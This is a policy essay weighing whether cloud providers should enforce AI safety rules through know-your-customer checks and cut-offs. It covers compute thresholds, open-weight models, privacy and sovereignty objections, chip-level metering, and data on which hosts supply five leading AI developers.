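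Microsoft returned to the subject on 8 December 2026 with five steps it wants Congress to take. One would require cloud providers to know the customers who access AI models, according to Giella (2026), *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*. Mills (2026), *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, describes the duty as one on providers that sell frontier-scale compute, which would cover far fewer customers. Mills also reports that the plan exempts open-weight and smaller models and would let the government delay or halt the release of a model it judged too dangerous.

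The plan also mixes safety with rivalry between states. Providers would have to report questionable behaviour by customers developing AI, which *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) describes as part of an effort to curb harmful AI development by American rivals. Microsoft has its own interest in the plan because it is a hyperscaler that can afford the checks. Heim and colleagues warn that compliance costs could keep smaller companies out and strengthen the largest providers.

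### International versions

Both founding proposals extend beyond the United States, because customers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim suggest an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues consider a club in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their compute providers. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the allies keep their lead in chips. They also expect less agreement than in banking. Most governments want to stop terrorist financing, but some may attract AI companies with light rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

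Privacy is another obstacle, because European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that if a customer's government is a US ally, the provider could report the customer to that government, which would then share some of the information with Washington.

Several proposals from 2025 go much further and would use control of compute to stop dangerous development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development. An institute would need someone to carry out the pause, and if the developer rents its machines, the obvious candidate is the cloud provider. Deciding whether to order a pause would be difficult because, as Scholefield and colleagues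 acknowledge, current tests cannot certify a model as safe.

The thresholds proposed for international agreements in their review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, all below the 10²⁶ in the American state laws. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs 10²¹ operations in about a month, so the lowest threshold would cover a great many universities and small firms.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set size. The system would include know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a global chip registry, limits on chip production and chips that enforce their own FLOP limits. The paper compares KYC with payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying the worker, and inspections with a later tax audit. It does not assume that the political will for such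 a system exists.

Other proposals give providers a smaller role. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would accept continuous on-site verification of chip use in declared clusters, and some might build on the light monitoring that cloud companies already do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats billing and KYC records as evidence that a treaty's inspectors could use. It cautions mainly that each provider's records cover only its own customers and omit machines that developers own.

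### What has to be true

The proposals rest on five premises, and the evidence from finance and cloud computing has to bear them out.

For the scheme to work, the provider's records must be more reliable than the developer's. Heim and colleagues base their argument for this mainly on incentives, but many providers share the developer's incentives. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers that rent from them. Heim and colleagues see an unusually strong temptation to collude on false reports in such cases. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep the two sides independent, like those for corporations that own banks. Without these safeguards, the scheme would work best for developers with no close tie to their provider, which excludes many frontier developers.

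The case also depends on leading developers needing hardware that is available in only a few places. If they can avoid the large providers, the other premises hardly matter. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that it was impractical for most developers to build and run their own data centres, but a year later Heim and colleagues noted that many did. Better algorithms could also reduce developers' dependence on the large providers. Both proposals would have governments revise the threshold regularly, which helps when a given capability needs less compute but not when a developer owns its chips.

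To act as enforcers, providers must already hold the information that a regulator needs. They clearly know how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours. They have more trouble telling what the customer is doing, especially if it disguises its work, and Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for reporting customers to a regulator.

The scheme must affect few customers, or the costs and mistaken refusals will grow as they did in banking. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use far less than the threshold and a handful to use far more, with almost nobody near it. That is plausible if the threshold is set for the largest models. A much lower threshold, or a duty that covered everyone who runs a powerful model, would affect far more people.

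Finally, withdrawing access has to stop the work. A government can't recall a chip that has gone abroad, but a provider can shut off rented computing power at any stage, as Heim and Egan stress in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*. A developer that has saved a copy of its half-trained model elsewhere can still continue wherever it finds enough chips.

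## Two cases against cloud enforcement

Some critics of these premises think the cloud is the wrong place to enforce safety rules, because much of the danger now comes from things a provider does not measure. Others think the power to cut developers off would be too effective, and that governments would misuse it. Most critics in both groups were responding to compute thresholds, the Commerce Department's 2024 customer-identification proposal or American export controls rather than the scheme just described, so not all of their arguments apply to safety rules.

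### Whether compute measures danger

A cloud provider can count operations, so the proposals use a compute threshold to decide which customers the provider should check. If compute is a poor guide to danger, the provider will check the wrong customers.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made an early and influential version of this argument. When she wrote it, no deployed model had passed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Biden's order, and no government had explained the choice of that number or of the EU's 10²⁵. She listed small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. She credited better training data and methods for much of the progress. She proposed keeping a threshold but moving it each year with the models released that year, and adding an index that combines several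 measures of risk.

Her comparisons prove less than they seem to. They are based on parameter counts, and a small model can still use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. They also tend to be between newer and older models. This makes them good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute is a poor way to compare models released in the same year.

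A fixed threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. One developer may account for several of these models, but the threshold would have to keep rising for the checks to affect only the handful of customers that Egan and Heim expect.

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, raised a problem that a rising threshold doesn't fix. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, give better answers when they use more compute on a question. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with extra training, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

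effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training (the main training run), a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If a user then applies 10,000 times the usual compute (four orders of magnitude more) to a question, the gain is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. The model performs about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the American thresholds, though its developer stayed far below all of these thresholds.

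The 0.7 is a rough figure. Research that Ord cites puts it between 0.5 and 1, so the answer could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. Extra inference helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and with many techniques the gains eventually stop. Ord was writing when leading labs reportedly saw little benefit from larger pre-training runs, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether that slowdown lasted. He also sees no easy fix, because a threshold that included inference would depend partly on how people use a model, and the law would have to regulate uses as well as models.

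In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI add two more sources of capability that a count of training operations misses. The first is software built around a model to give it tools and break up its tasks. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. The second is restricted data, such as classified research. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute.

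Supporters of thresholds concede much of this and defend a narrower claim. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as one tool among many, using compute to pick out the models worth examining and tests to show how dangerous they are. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, adds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. Goemans and colleagues accept that Big Sleep and similar systems were built on models at or near the frontier, but reply that as cheaper models improve, more people can use them to do harm.

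How much this matters depends on what happens to a developer that crosses the threshold. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball thought a compute threshold was good enough to ensure that four leading companies talked to the government, but probably ineffective for any rule that placed a real burden on developers. Filing a report is a small burden, but losing access to compute could ruin a developer. The argument is therefore stronger against using cloud providers as enforcers than against using them as record keepers.

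### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can undo the release. Users can remove the model's safeguards and run it on any suitable machine, so cloud providers cannot stop them by closing an account.

These models are close behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Someone who loses access to the best closed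 model can therefore get an open one about as good within months.

Several writers conclude that the chokepoint is already failing. *Beyond Training* reports one researcher's view that efficient open-weight models have made the chokepoint partly obsolete. A commentary in Just Security makes a similar point about American export controls, which are meant to slow China down, not to make models safer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments may lose more in visibility than they gain in safety if they restrict access without offering a supervised alternative.

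A delay of several months still has value if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the newest models can find. A provider could also step in while an open-weight model is being trained, but only if the developer rents from a provider subject to the rules. A Chinese company training on its own machines would not be affected.

Ord's argument partly helps supporters of cloud enforcement. If strong performance requires enormous amounts of inference, even a free model is expensive to use, because the user needs many chips and may have to rent them. On this basis, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests requiring cloud providers to track customers' inference and report any customer whose total goes far enough beyond the compute used to train the model, unless the use is authorised or the customer is a trusted party.

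Ordinary businesses could cross such a threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. A company using that many chips to run a popular chatbot on an open model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match the model's training compute in about a month. The provider would need a long list of trusted customers, or it would have to find out what each customer was doing. Caputo acknowledges that his scheme is more intrusive than counting training runs, and that it might not work if dangerous uses need no more compute than harmless ones.

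### What a host knows, and what the checks cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejected the comparison with banks in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). Banks must report suspicious transactions, and those reports are useful because a bank sees what its customer is doing with the money. A cloud infrastructure provider generally cannot see its customers' content. ITIF also doubted that anyone could define a suspicious amount of computing the way American banking rules define a large cash transaction.

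ITIF argued that identity checks mostly identify honest customers, because criminals use stolen cards, shell companies or accounts bought from customers who have already passed. Its example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that used valid accounts and kept access to some American systems for at least five years. This example is stronger evidence about hackers than about AI developers. A hacker may need one small server, whereas a customer that wants 50,000 H100s has to negotiate a large contract.

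In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of finished models. The basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial production, but they were ready only where the company running the model cooperated and the user had limited skills. None was adequate against a company backed by a state's resources.

Goemans and colleagues think providers could do better by combining signals. An automated filter might flag a request that looks like work on a pathogen, and if the customer's compute use jumped at the same time, the provider would be justified in opening a few selected logs. This is easier when the provider hosts the model. A customer that rents bare machines and runs its own software sends no requests through the provider's filter, so for such customers the method would need advances in confidential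 computing.

Supporters can avoid part of the problem by having the provider check just for a filed safety notice, though the notice proves only that the developer filed it.

The other complaint is about cost. ITIF pointed out that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without making domestic ones prove they are domestic. Staff would have to verify documents from around the world, in many languages and mostly by hand, which would delay new customers and send some to foreign competitors. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that collecting data on purely American transactions exceeded the department's authority. i2Coalition, a trade body for hosting companies and data centres, noted in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized.

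These objections apply much more to the 2024 proposal, which covered every account regardless of size, than to Egan and Heim's scheme, which covers only very large customers. Al Ramiah and colleagues also limit their version to customers above a compute threshold. They call it a natural extension of KYC's success in finance, though whether KYC has succeeded there is disputed.

### Other places to put the duty

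If cloud providers are the wrong enforcers, the law could put the duty on the developer. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance. It covers an organisation's internal reporting channels, safety committees and release approvals, and stricter versions would require a company to register or get permission to operate. California and New York already do a little of this, since their heavier duties depend on a company's revenue as well as on its models' compute. Such rules apply however a company improves its models, so they could require a new safety review when a developer lets a model reason for longer or gives it new tools.

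Goemans and colleagues also note that entity rules work badly for open-weight models and loose groups of developers, that licences can protect established companies from competition, and that compliance can turn into paperwork. Another weakness is that a regulator enforcing the rules would depend on the company's own account of itself, which is the problem that led Heim and colleagues to cloud providers.

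Governments could also build checks into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also by Ansari, compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, until a new licence tops it up. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them take up about half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.
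- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure inspects everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip down.
- Regulators could reuse counters that the H100 already contains. This is the cheapest design and the easiest to cheat, because the counters were meant for debugging and firmware can reach them.

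A meter in the chip would work on machines that developers own, which no cloud provider can watch, but the technology isn't ready. By one estimate that Ansari cites, chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop it and another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If work began now, enough would be in use sometime between 2032 and 2034, and chips already sold would have no meter. The plan also relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects their lead to shrink over a similar period.

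### A switch with other uses

The second group of critics has the opposite worry. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), an American civil-liberties group, supported the 2024 proposal's aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but objected to the information the government would collect. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Under the proposal, providers would have routinely sent the government names, addresses and payment details. The definition of which models triggered reporting was also vague. It covered models that could help with cyberattacks, including by generating disinformation, and CDT pointed out that this described nearly every large model.

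The identity checks also put customers' privacy at risk. Companies would probably keep copies of passports to show auditors that they had done the checks, and some of those passports would belong to journalists and dissidents. Providers would have to keep data on foreign customers for two years after an account closed, which would make the providers attractive to the hackers the rule was meant to stop. CDT wanted the department to drop the automatic reports, or limit them to companies outside the Act, and to require providers to destroy proof of American status promptly. The Global Network Initiative raised concerns about the same duties to collect and disclose users' data in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024).

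These are mainly objections to the panopticon. Critics of the chokepoint fear that a government will find new uses for it. Most of the cost of a cut-off system comes from setting it up, which involves identifying customers, training staff and agreeing on a procedure, so adding another target later costs very little. Caputo warns that if governments can closely monitor and control a technology that people depend on, abuses of their rights could proliferate, and that bottlenecks created for regulation can also help companies shut out competitors. The purpose of these controls can shift easily. Egan and Heim designed their checks around export control and noted that they could also be used for safety rules. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to deal with a safety problem. Critics can also cite financial sanctions that drifted from their original purpose.

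Supporters can fairly reply that any cloud company can already close an account under its contract, and that a government can privately pressure it to do so. A statute could limit the permitted grounds and require notice and an appeal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which makes a broad case for governing AI through compute, concedes that badly designed controls carry serious risks and proposes guardrails.

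CDT's fears about individuals are also less pressing for training, because people such as journalists don't train models with 10²⁶ FLOP. A scheme limited to the largest training runs would mostly hold records on companies. If governments extended it to inference, as the first group's arguments seem to require, many more ordinary customers would come under scrutiny.

### Neutral infrastructure

Other critics would object even if the government never misused the power. They believe that a company supplying something everyone needs should serve all lawful customers on equal terms and leave their conduct to the police and the courts. Telephone companies have traditionally worked this way, connecting calls without asking what the callers will discuss, and the law does not generally hold them responsible for what is said.

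The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has long applied this principle to hosting companies and other businesses that keep websites running. These companies know little about the context of what their customers do, and a host that wants to stop one user may have to take down a whole service. Cutting off one customer over its conduct also makes the next demand harder to refuse. ITIF made a more commercial version of the argument, saying that how customers use a service for legitimate business is none of the provider's concern and that providers do not want to monitor and report on them.

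Cloud companies are not very neutral now, though. Their terms of service already forbid some lawful activities, and the largest providers sell their own AI models while renting machines to rival developers. A narrow legal duty might make them more even-handed, since a provider that may cut off a developer only for a missing safety notice has less room to favor its own AI division.

Neutrality also depends on someone else being able to enforce the law. The police can investigate telephone fraud without relying on the phone company's judgment, but Perez found that American law gives no official a general power to halt an AI system. Congress could create that power and apply it to developers, with the provider acting only on a court order. This would address most of the neutrality argument, but a large training run could finish before the court ruled.

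### One country's switch

The largest cloud companies are American, so cloud enforcement would let a foreign government cut off computing in most of the world. Advocates of European digital sovereignty want essential computing run by companies that no foreign government can command. Their standard example of the danger is the CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad. The conditions of France's security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, effectively exclude American companies. ITIF considers the label discriminatory, but it expected compulsory reports on AI training to give other governments the same reason to adopt similar rules. It argued that foreign customers do not want Washington to know how they develop AI. CDT added that keeping data on every foreign customer for two years would conflict with EU privacy law, which in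 many circumstances requires companies to delete data they no longer use.

The events of June 2026 strengthened this argument. Washington lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models within weeks, but according to a commentary in Lawfare, the loss of trust among users abroad would be hard to repair. A leading Japanese lab promoted its new model as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to protect themselves with open-weight models. The order restricted access to finished models, not rented chips, but foreign customers may not see much difference.

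Farrell and Newman similarly warned in 2019 that the more a state exploits its control of a hub, the more reason other states and companies have to weaken or bypass it. A government that freely uses its power over cloud providers may therefore lose some of that power.

Egan and Heim's answer is common international standards and a body to supervise them, as with money laundering. That might satisfy a government that objects to unilateral American control, but not one that wants no foreign company involved at all. Sovereignty is not an argument against cloud enforcement itself, though, because France could require French cloud providers to enforce the AI Act, and the EU could do the same across its own market.

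### Too weak or too strong

The two cases contradict each other when applied to the same developer. If the developer can easily move its work elsewhere, cutting off its cloud access will not enforce safety rules or let a government do it much harm. If it has nowhere else to go, a cutoff can enforce the rules, but a government can also abuse that power to harm it.

Both cases can be right about different developers, which may be the worst outcome. A state-backed lab with its own chips would escape enforcement, while a start-up would lose its business over a missing form. ITIF made both claims in one filing, predicting that criminals would cheat their way past the checks and that law-abiding foreign customers would leave. The balance may also shift, because the power of cloud enforcement could be strong for the next few years, when a government is most tempted to use it, and weaken as alternatives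 grow.

The remedies conflict too. Monitoring inference, sharing customer lists between providers and putting meters in chips would all close gaps that the first group complains about, and each would give governments more of the power that worries the second. Court orders, high thresholds and short retention periods would reassure the second group and leave more gaps. Any design has to settle for some of each problem, and how much depends on six questions on which banking and cloud computing offer evidence:

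- Can leading AI developers do without the large cloud providers?
- Can a provider see enough to find a breach of a safety rule?
- Does a cut-off stop its target, or just delay it and raise its costs? Supporters need a delay long enough for a regulator to act.
- Do states that fear a hub build working substitutes, and how long does that take? Farrell and Newman's warning has less force if the substitutes are slow, costly or poor.
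- Do companies that face penalties for serving the wrong customer also turn away lawful ones?
- Have governments kept such powers to their original purpose, and have courts or legislatures stopped them when they did not? Supporters rely on legal guardrails, and the second group of critics doubts that these will hold.

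## Whether AI developers can do without the large providers

A company that expects a dollar payment from abroad can hardly avoid the main financial networks. SWIFT linked about 11,000 institutions a decade ago, and no rival comes close. About half of the payments banks send over it, by value, are in dollars, and the dollar is on one side of almost nine in ten currency trades. Most large dollar payments between countries clear through CHIPS, which has only about forty member banks. They all operate in the United States, so one Treasury order binds them all, and a foreign bank that loses its New York correspondent bank cannot simply switch to another.

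No cloud company has SWIFT's position. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), citing the research firm Synergy, reports that customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon took 26 percent of this, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 percent each, SpaceX 3 percent and CoreWeave, a leading neocloud, 2 percent. The top three's combined share was 61 percent, down from 63 percent a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). These figures include spending on ordinary work such as storing files and running websites, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out accelerators.

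Ownership of the chips is more concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. But these companies do not rent out everything they own. Meta has no cloud division, and Google kept about half of its AI compute for other uses in 2025.

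Epoch AI estimates that Google has computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, measured by peak speed, which implies a world total near 20 million. By this rough calculation, the 29 percent outside the five companies equals almost 6 million H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold, needs about 100,000 H100s for a month, so developers avoiding all five companies could in theory carry out more than fifty such runs at once. In practice, the remaining chips have many owners, some of them in China, and other customers have already booked a lot of them.

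Neoclouds, the obvious place to look for spare machines, are growing fast. CoreWeave's revenue grew 112 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $2.6 billion, and Nebius's grew 454 percent, to $582 million. But both companies had almost sold out their available capacity, according to CFi.CN's *NEOCLOUD业绩暴增 算力租赁订单规模持续扩张* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. A developer looking for a new host is therefore limited more by the shortage of free machines, which could ease, than by a lack of alternative companies.

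Developers can also leave the large cloud providers. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, was founded in 2023 and trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. By September 2024 it had 100,000 accelerators running in its own data centre, Colossus 1, near Memphis, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Egan and Heim were right that most developers could not do this, since Colossus cost about $6 billion in 2024 alone. But the few that can afford it are the ones safety laws are mainly meant to cover.

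xAI is now part of SpaceX, which rents out machines to other developers. SpaceX's two campuses had about one gigawatt of computing capacity by March 2026, roughly half of what OpenAI used from all its hosts at the end of 2025. It would be very hard for a newcomer to become a major clearer of dollars that quickly.

### Five developers and their hosts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists most of their hosts and what their parent companies own. Gibson's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) and *Adding it Up* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, describe Anthropic's newer contracts. *Adding it Up* compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings.

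| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents, with 90% range) | Hosts in late 2026 | What the developer or its parent owns | Home jurisdiction of the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Very little | United States |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | Google, which also rents from SpaceX | About 5 million at the end of 2025, shared with the rest of Google and its cloud customers | United States |
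| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave; contracts with Nscale, Lambda and Akamai | Very little, but it is starting to lease its own data centres | United States, except Nscale (United Kingdom) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Meta; rental deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius | About 2.3 million at the end of 2025, shared with Meta's advertising and recommendation systems | United States, except Nebius (Netherlands) |
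| SpaceXAI | 0.6 (0.6–0.7) | SpaceX; probably some from Oracle | About 1.4 million by mid-2026, some of it rented to others | United States |

The developers fall into two groups. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything. The other three mostly use machines that belong to their parent companies.

All five developers and nearly all their hosts are American, so a duty under federal law could cover almost all of this compute, even though no single company controls it. The case for a chokepoint depends more on shared jurisdiction than on any one provider's market share. That case does not extend to Chinese developers. Alibaba, for example, trains its own models and runs the fifth-largest cloud. Chinese companies also rent machines abroad, where the November 2026 export rule may apply, but that rule does not address model safety.

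### How much a duty would cover

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, around 30% of the world's total, and Epoch AI expects that share to grow. How much of this computing power a duty on the three largest hyperscalers would cover depends on whether the duty applies to their own AI divisions as well as their customers.

Amazon and Google hosted nearly all of Anthropic's 1.2 million at the end of 2025. Microsoft hosted part of OpenAI's 1.7 million. Epoch AI does not divide that figure among the hosts, so the table below assumes Microsoft hosted half. Google supplied the 1.6 million that its own lab used.

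| Who has the duty | Covering outside customers only | Covering their own AI divisions too |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 2.1 million (34%) | 3.6 million (59%) |
| Also Oracle, CoreWeave and other hosts | 3.1 million (50%) | 4.7 million (76%) |
| Also Meta and SpaceX, for clusters they own | 3.1 million (50%) | 6.1 million (100%) |

The first row depends heavily on how much of OpenAI's work Microsoft is assumed to host. Its figures would fall to 19 and 45 percent if Microsoft hosted none of that work, and rise to 48 and 74 percent if it hosted all of it. The second and third rows would not change. Epoch AI's ranges are also wide, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, which do not disclose how they divide their chips.

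About half of the compute these developers use comes from their own corporate group. The provider of that half cannot be the second source of information that Heim and colleagues wanted, since Google, for example, would be reporting on itself. A law could still require the owners to keep records and open them to inspectors, but that would be regulating developers directly. California's vetoed SB 1047 had the same gap, because its duties for cluster operators applied only when a customer used the machines.

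The share of the three hyperscalers has probably fallen since December 2025, because Anthropic has been adding hosts. In May 2026 it rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Its contracts for the coming years are spread much more widely than its past use:

- At least $121.3 billion is for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the machines.
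- Up to $120.5 billion is for SpaceX through 2029. Either side can end these deals on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*.
- About $45 billion is for Nscale, $35 billion for Lambda and $11.6 billion for Akamai.
- Rent of $125.2 billion is for data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes.

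Some of these sums may overlap. At face value, they would give the three hyperscalers roughly half of Anthropic's future spending, though these providers once hosted almost everything.

Anthropic Direct is also hard to classify as owning or renting. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. A duty that named the large cloud companies would not cover these landlords, but a duty on anyone who supplies large-scale compute might. However, the landlords may know little about what runs on the machines, and the lease would determine whether they could switch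 them off.

Each host also has less power to stop a developer that uses several. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Amazon's Trainium chips probably supplied about half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, so losing them would have badly hurt its business. Yet the remaining 600,000 or so H100 equivalents could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days if Anthropic had used them for nothing else. Every host would have to act at once to stop a training run of that size, as the New York banks do when the Treasury adds a name to its sanctions list.

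### Where the machines are

A government outside the United States has less control over these companies, but it can regulate machines on its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) examines which governments have such machines, using a census of three American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Cloud companies divide their data centres into "regions", each named after a nearby city, and customers choose the region where their work will run. In October 2023 the researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every region and the Nvidia chips it offered. They also interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers.

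They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 30 countries had a region with Nvidia accelerators, and China and the United States had almost half of these regions:

| | Regions with accelerators | With the H100 (2023) | With the A100 (2020) | With the V100 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| EU (27 countries) | 11 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Rest of the world | 41 | 0 | 13 | 36 |
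| Total | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the Compute North and countries with chips better suited to running finished models the Compute South. The remaining countries, most of the world, are Compute Deserts. With the A100 as the boundary, 17 countries were in the North and 13 in the South. American export controls, which kept the H100 out of China, explain part of this pattern, but not why Brazil or Switzerland had only the V100. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Nvidia's newest chips reach American data centres first, and that early demand there attracted further investment.

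A census of regions does not show how many chips each region has, because cloud companies keep those numbers secret, and it leaves out Google's TPUs, the smaller providers and all private clusters. The experts thought that chip counts would make the American lead look larger. The census is also three years old. In 2023, four of the five countries that the November 2026 export rule singled out for licences (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand) offered nothing newer than the V100. American officials now worry about large numbers of advanced chips passing through these four countries.

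For safety rules, the location of data centres matters most to the EU. The AI Act applies to a model on the European market wherever its developer trained it, but a duty on data centres within the EU would miss training in Indiana or Tennessee. To cover that training, the EU would have to require American providers to report on work they do in America, which the US government might resist. The United States is in an easier position because it can regulate both the machines on its own soil and American companies' machines abroad.

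### Hosts that compete with their customers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX host most of the rented compute in the first table, and all four develop AI models. Google and SpaceX compete directly with Anthropic while supplying it with machines. AI developers have no cooperative like SWIFT, which competing banks founded and own together to avoid depending on a rival's payment system.

According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's business in ways that inform their own strategies. A safety duty would give cloud providers more of this information, since they would have to ask what their customers are training and when. It would also give them a legal reason to suspend a competitor. While chips are scarce, a cloud company that suspends a developer can use the freed machines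 for its own models or rent them to someone else, whereas a bank that closes an account usually loses a customer and gains nothing comparable.

There is little public evidence that a hyperscaler has used its position in this way, although press reports said Amazon played a part in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The risk would grow if a host had to judge whether a rival's safety testing was good enough, instead of only checking for a filed notice.

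### Hosts that own part of their customers

A host with a large investment in a developer has the opposite motive. Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on the investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI.

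If a suspension reduced the value of Amazon's holding by 1 percent, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion, roughly 800 times New York's largest fine for a developer, $3 million. A similar fine on hosts would give Amazon no financial reason to report a breach that might alarm investors. The penalty in the November export rule, losing access to future chips, would be much harder to ignore.

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes, and ownership caps limit Amazon to 12 percent and Google to 14.99 percent. These terms make it harder for them to direct what Anthropic does, but they still profit when its value rises. American law largely keeps banks from owning commercial companies, so a bank seldom has a similar stake in a customer it must report.

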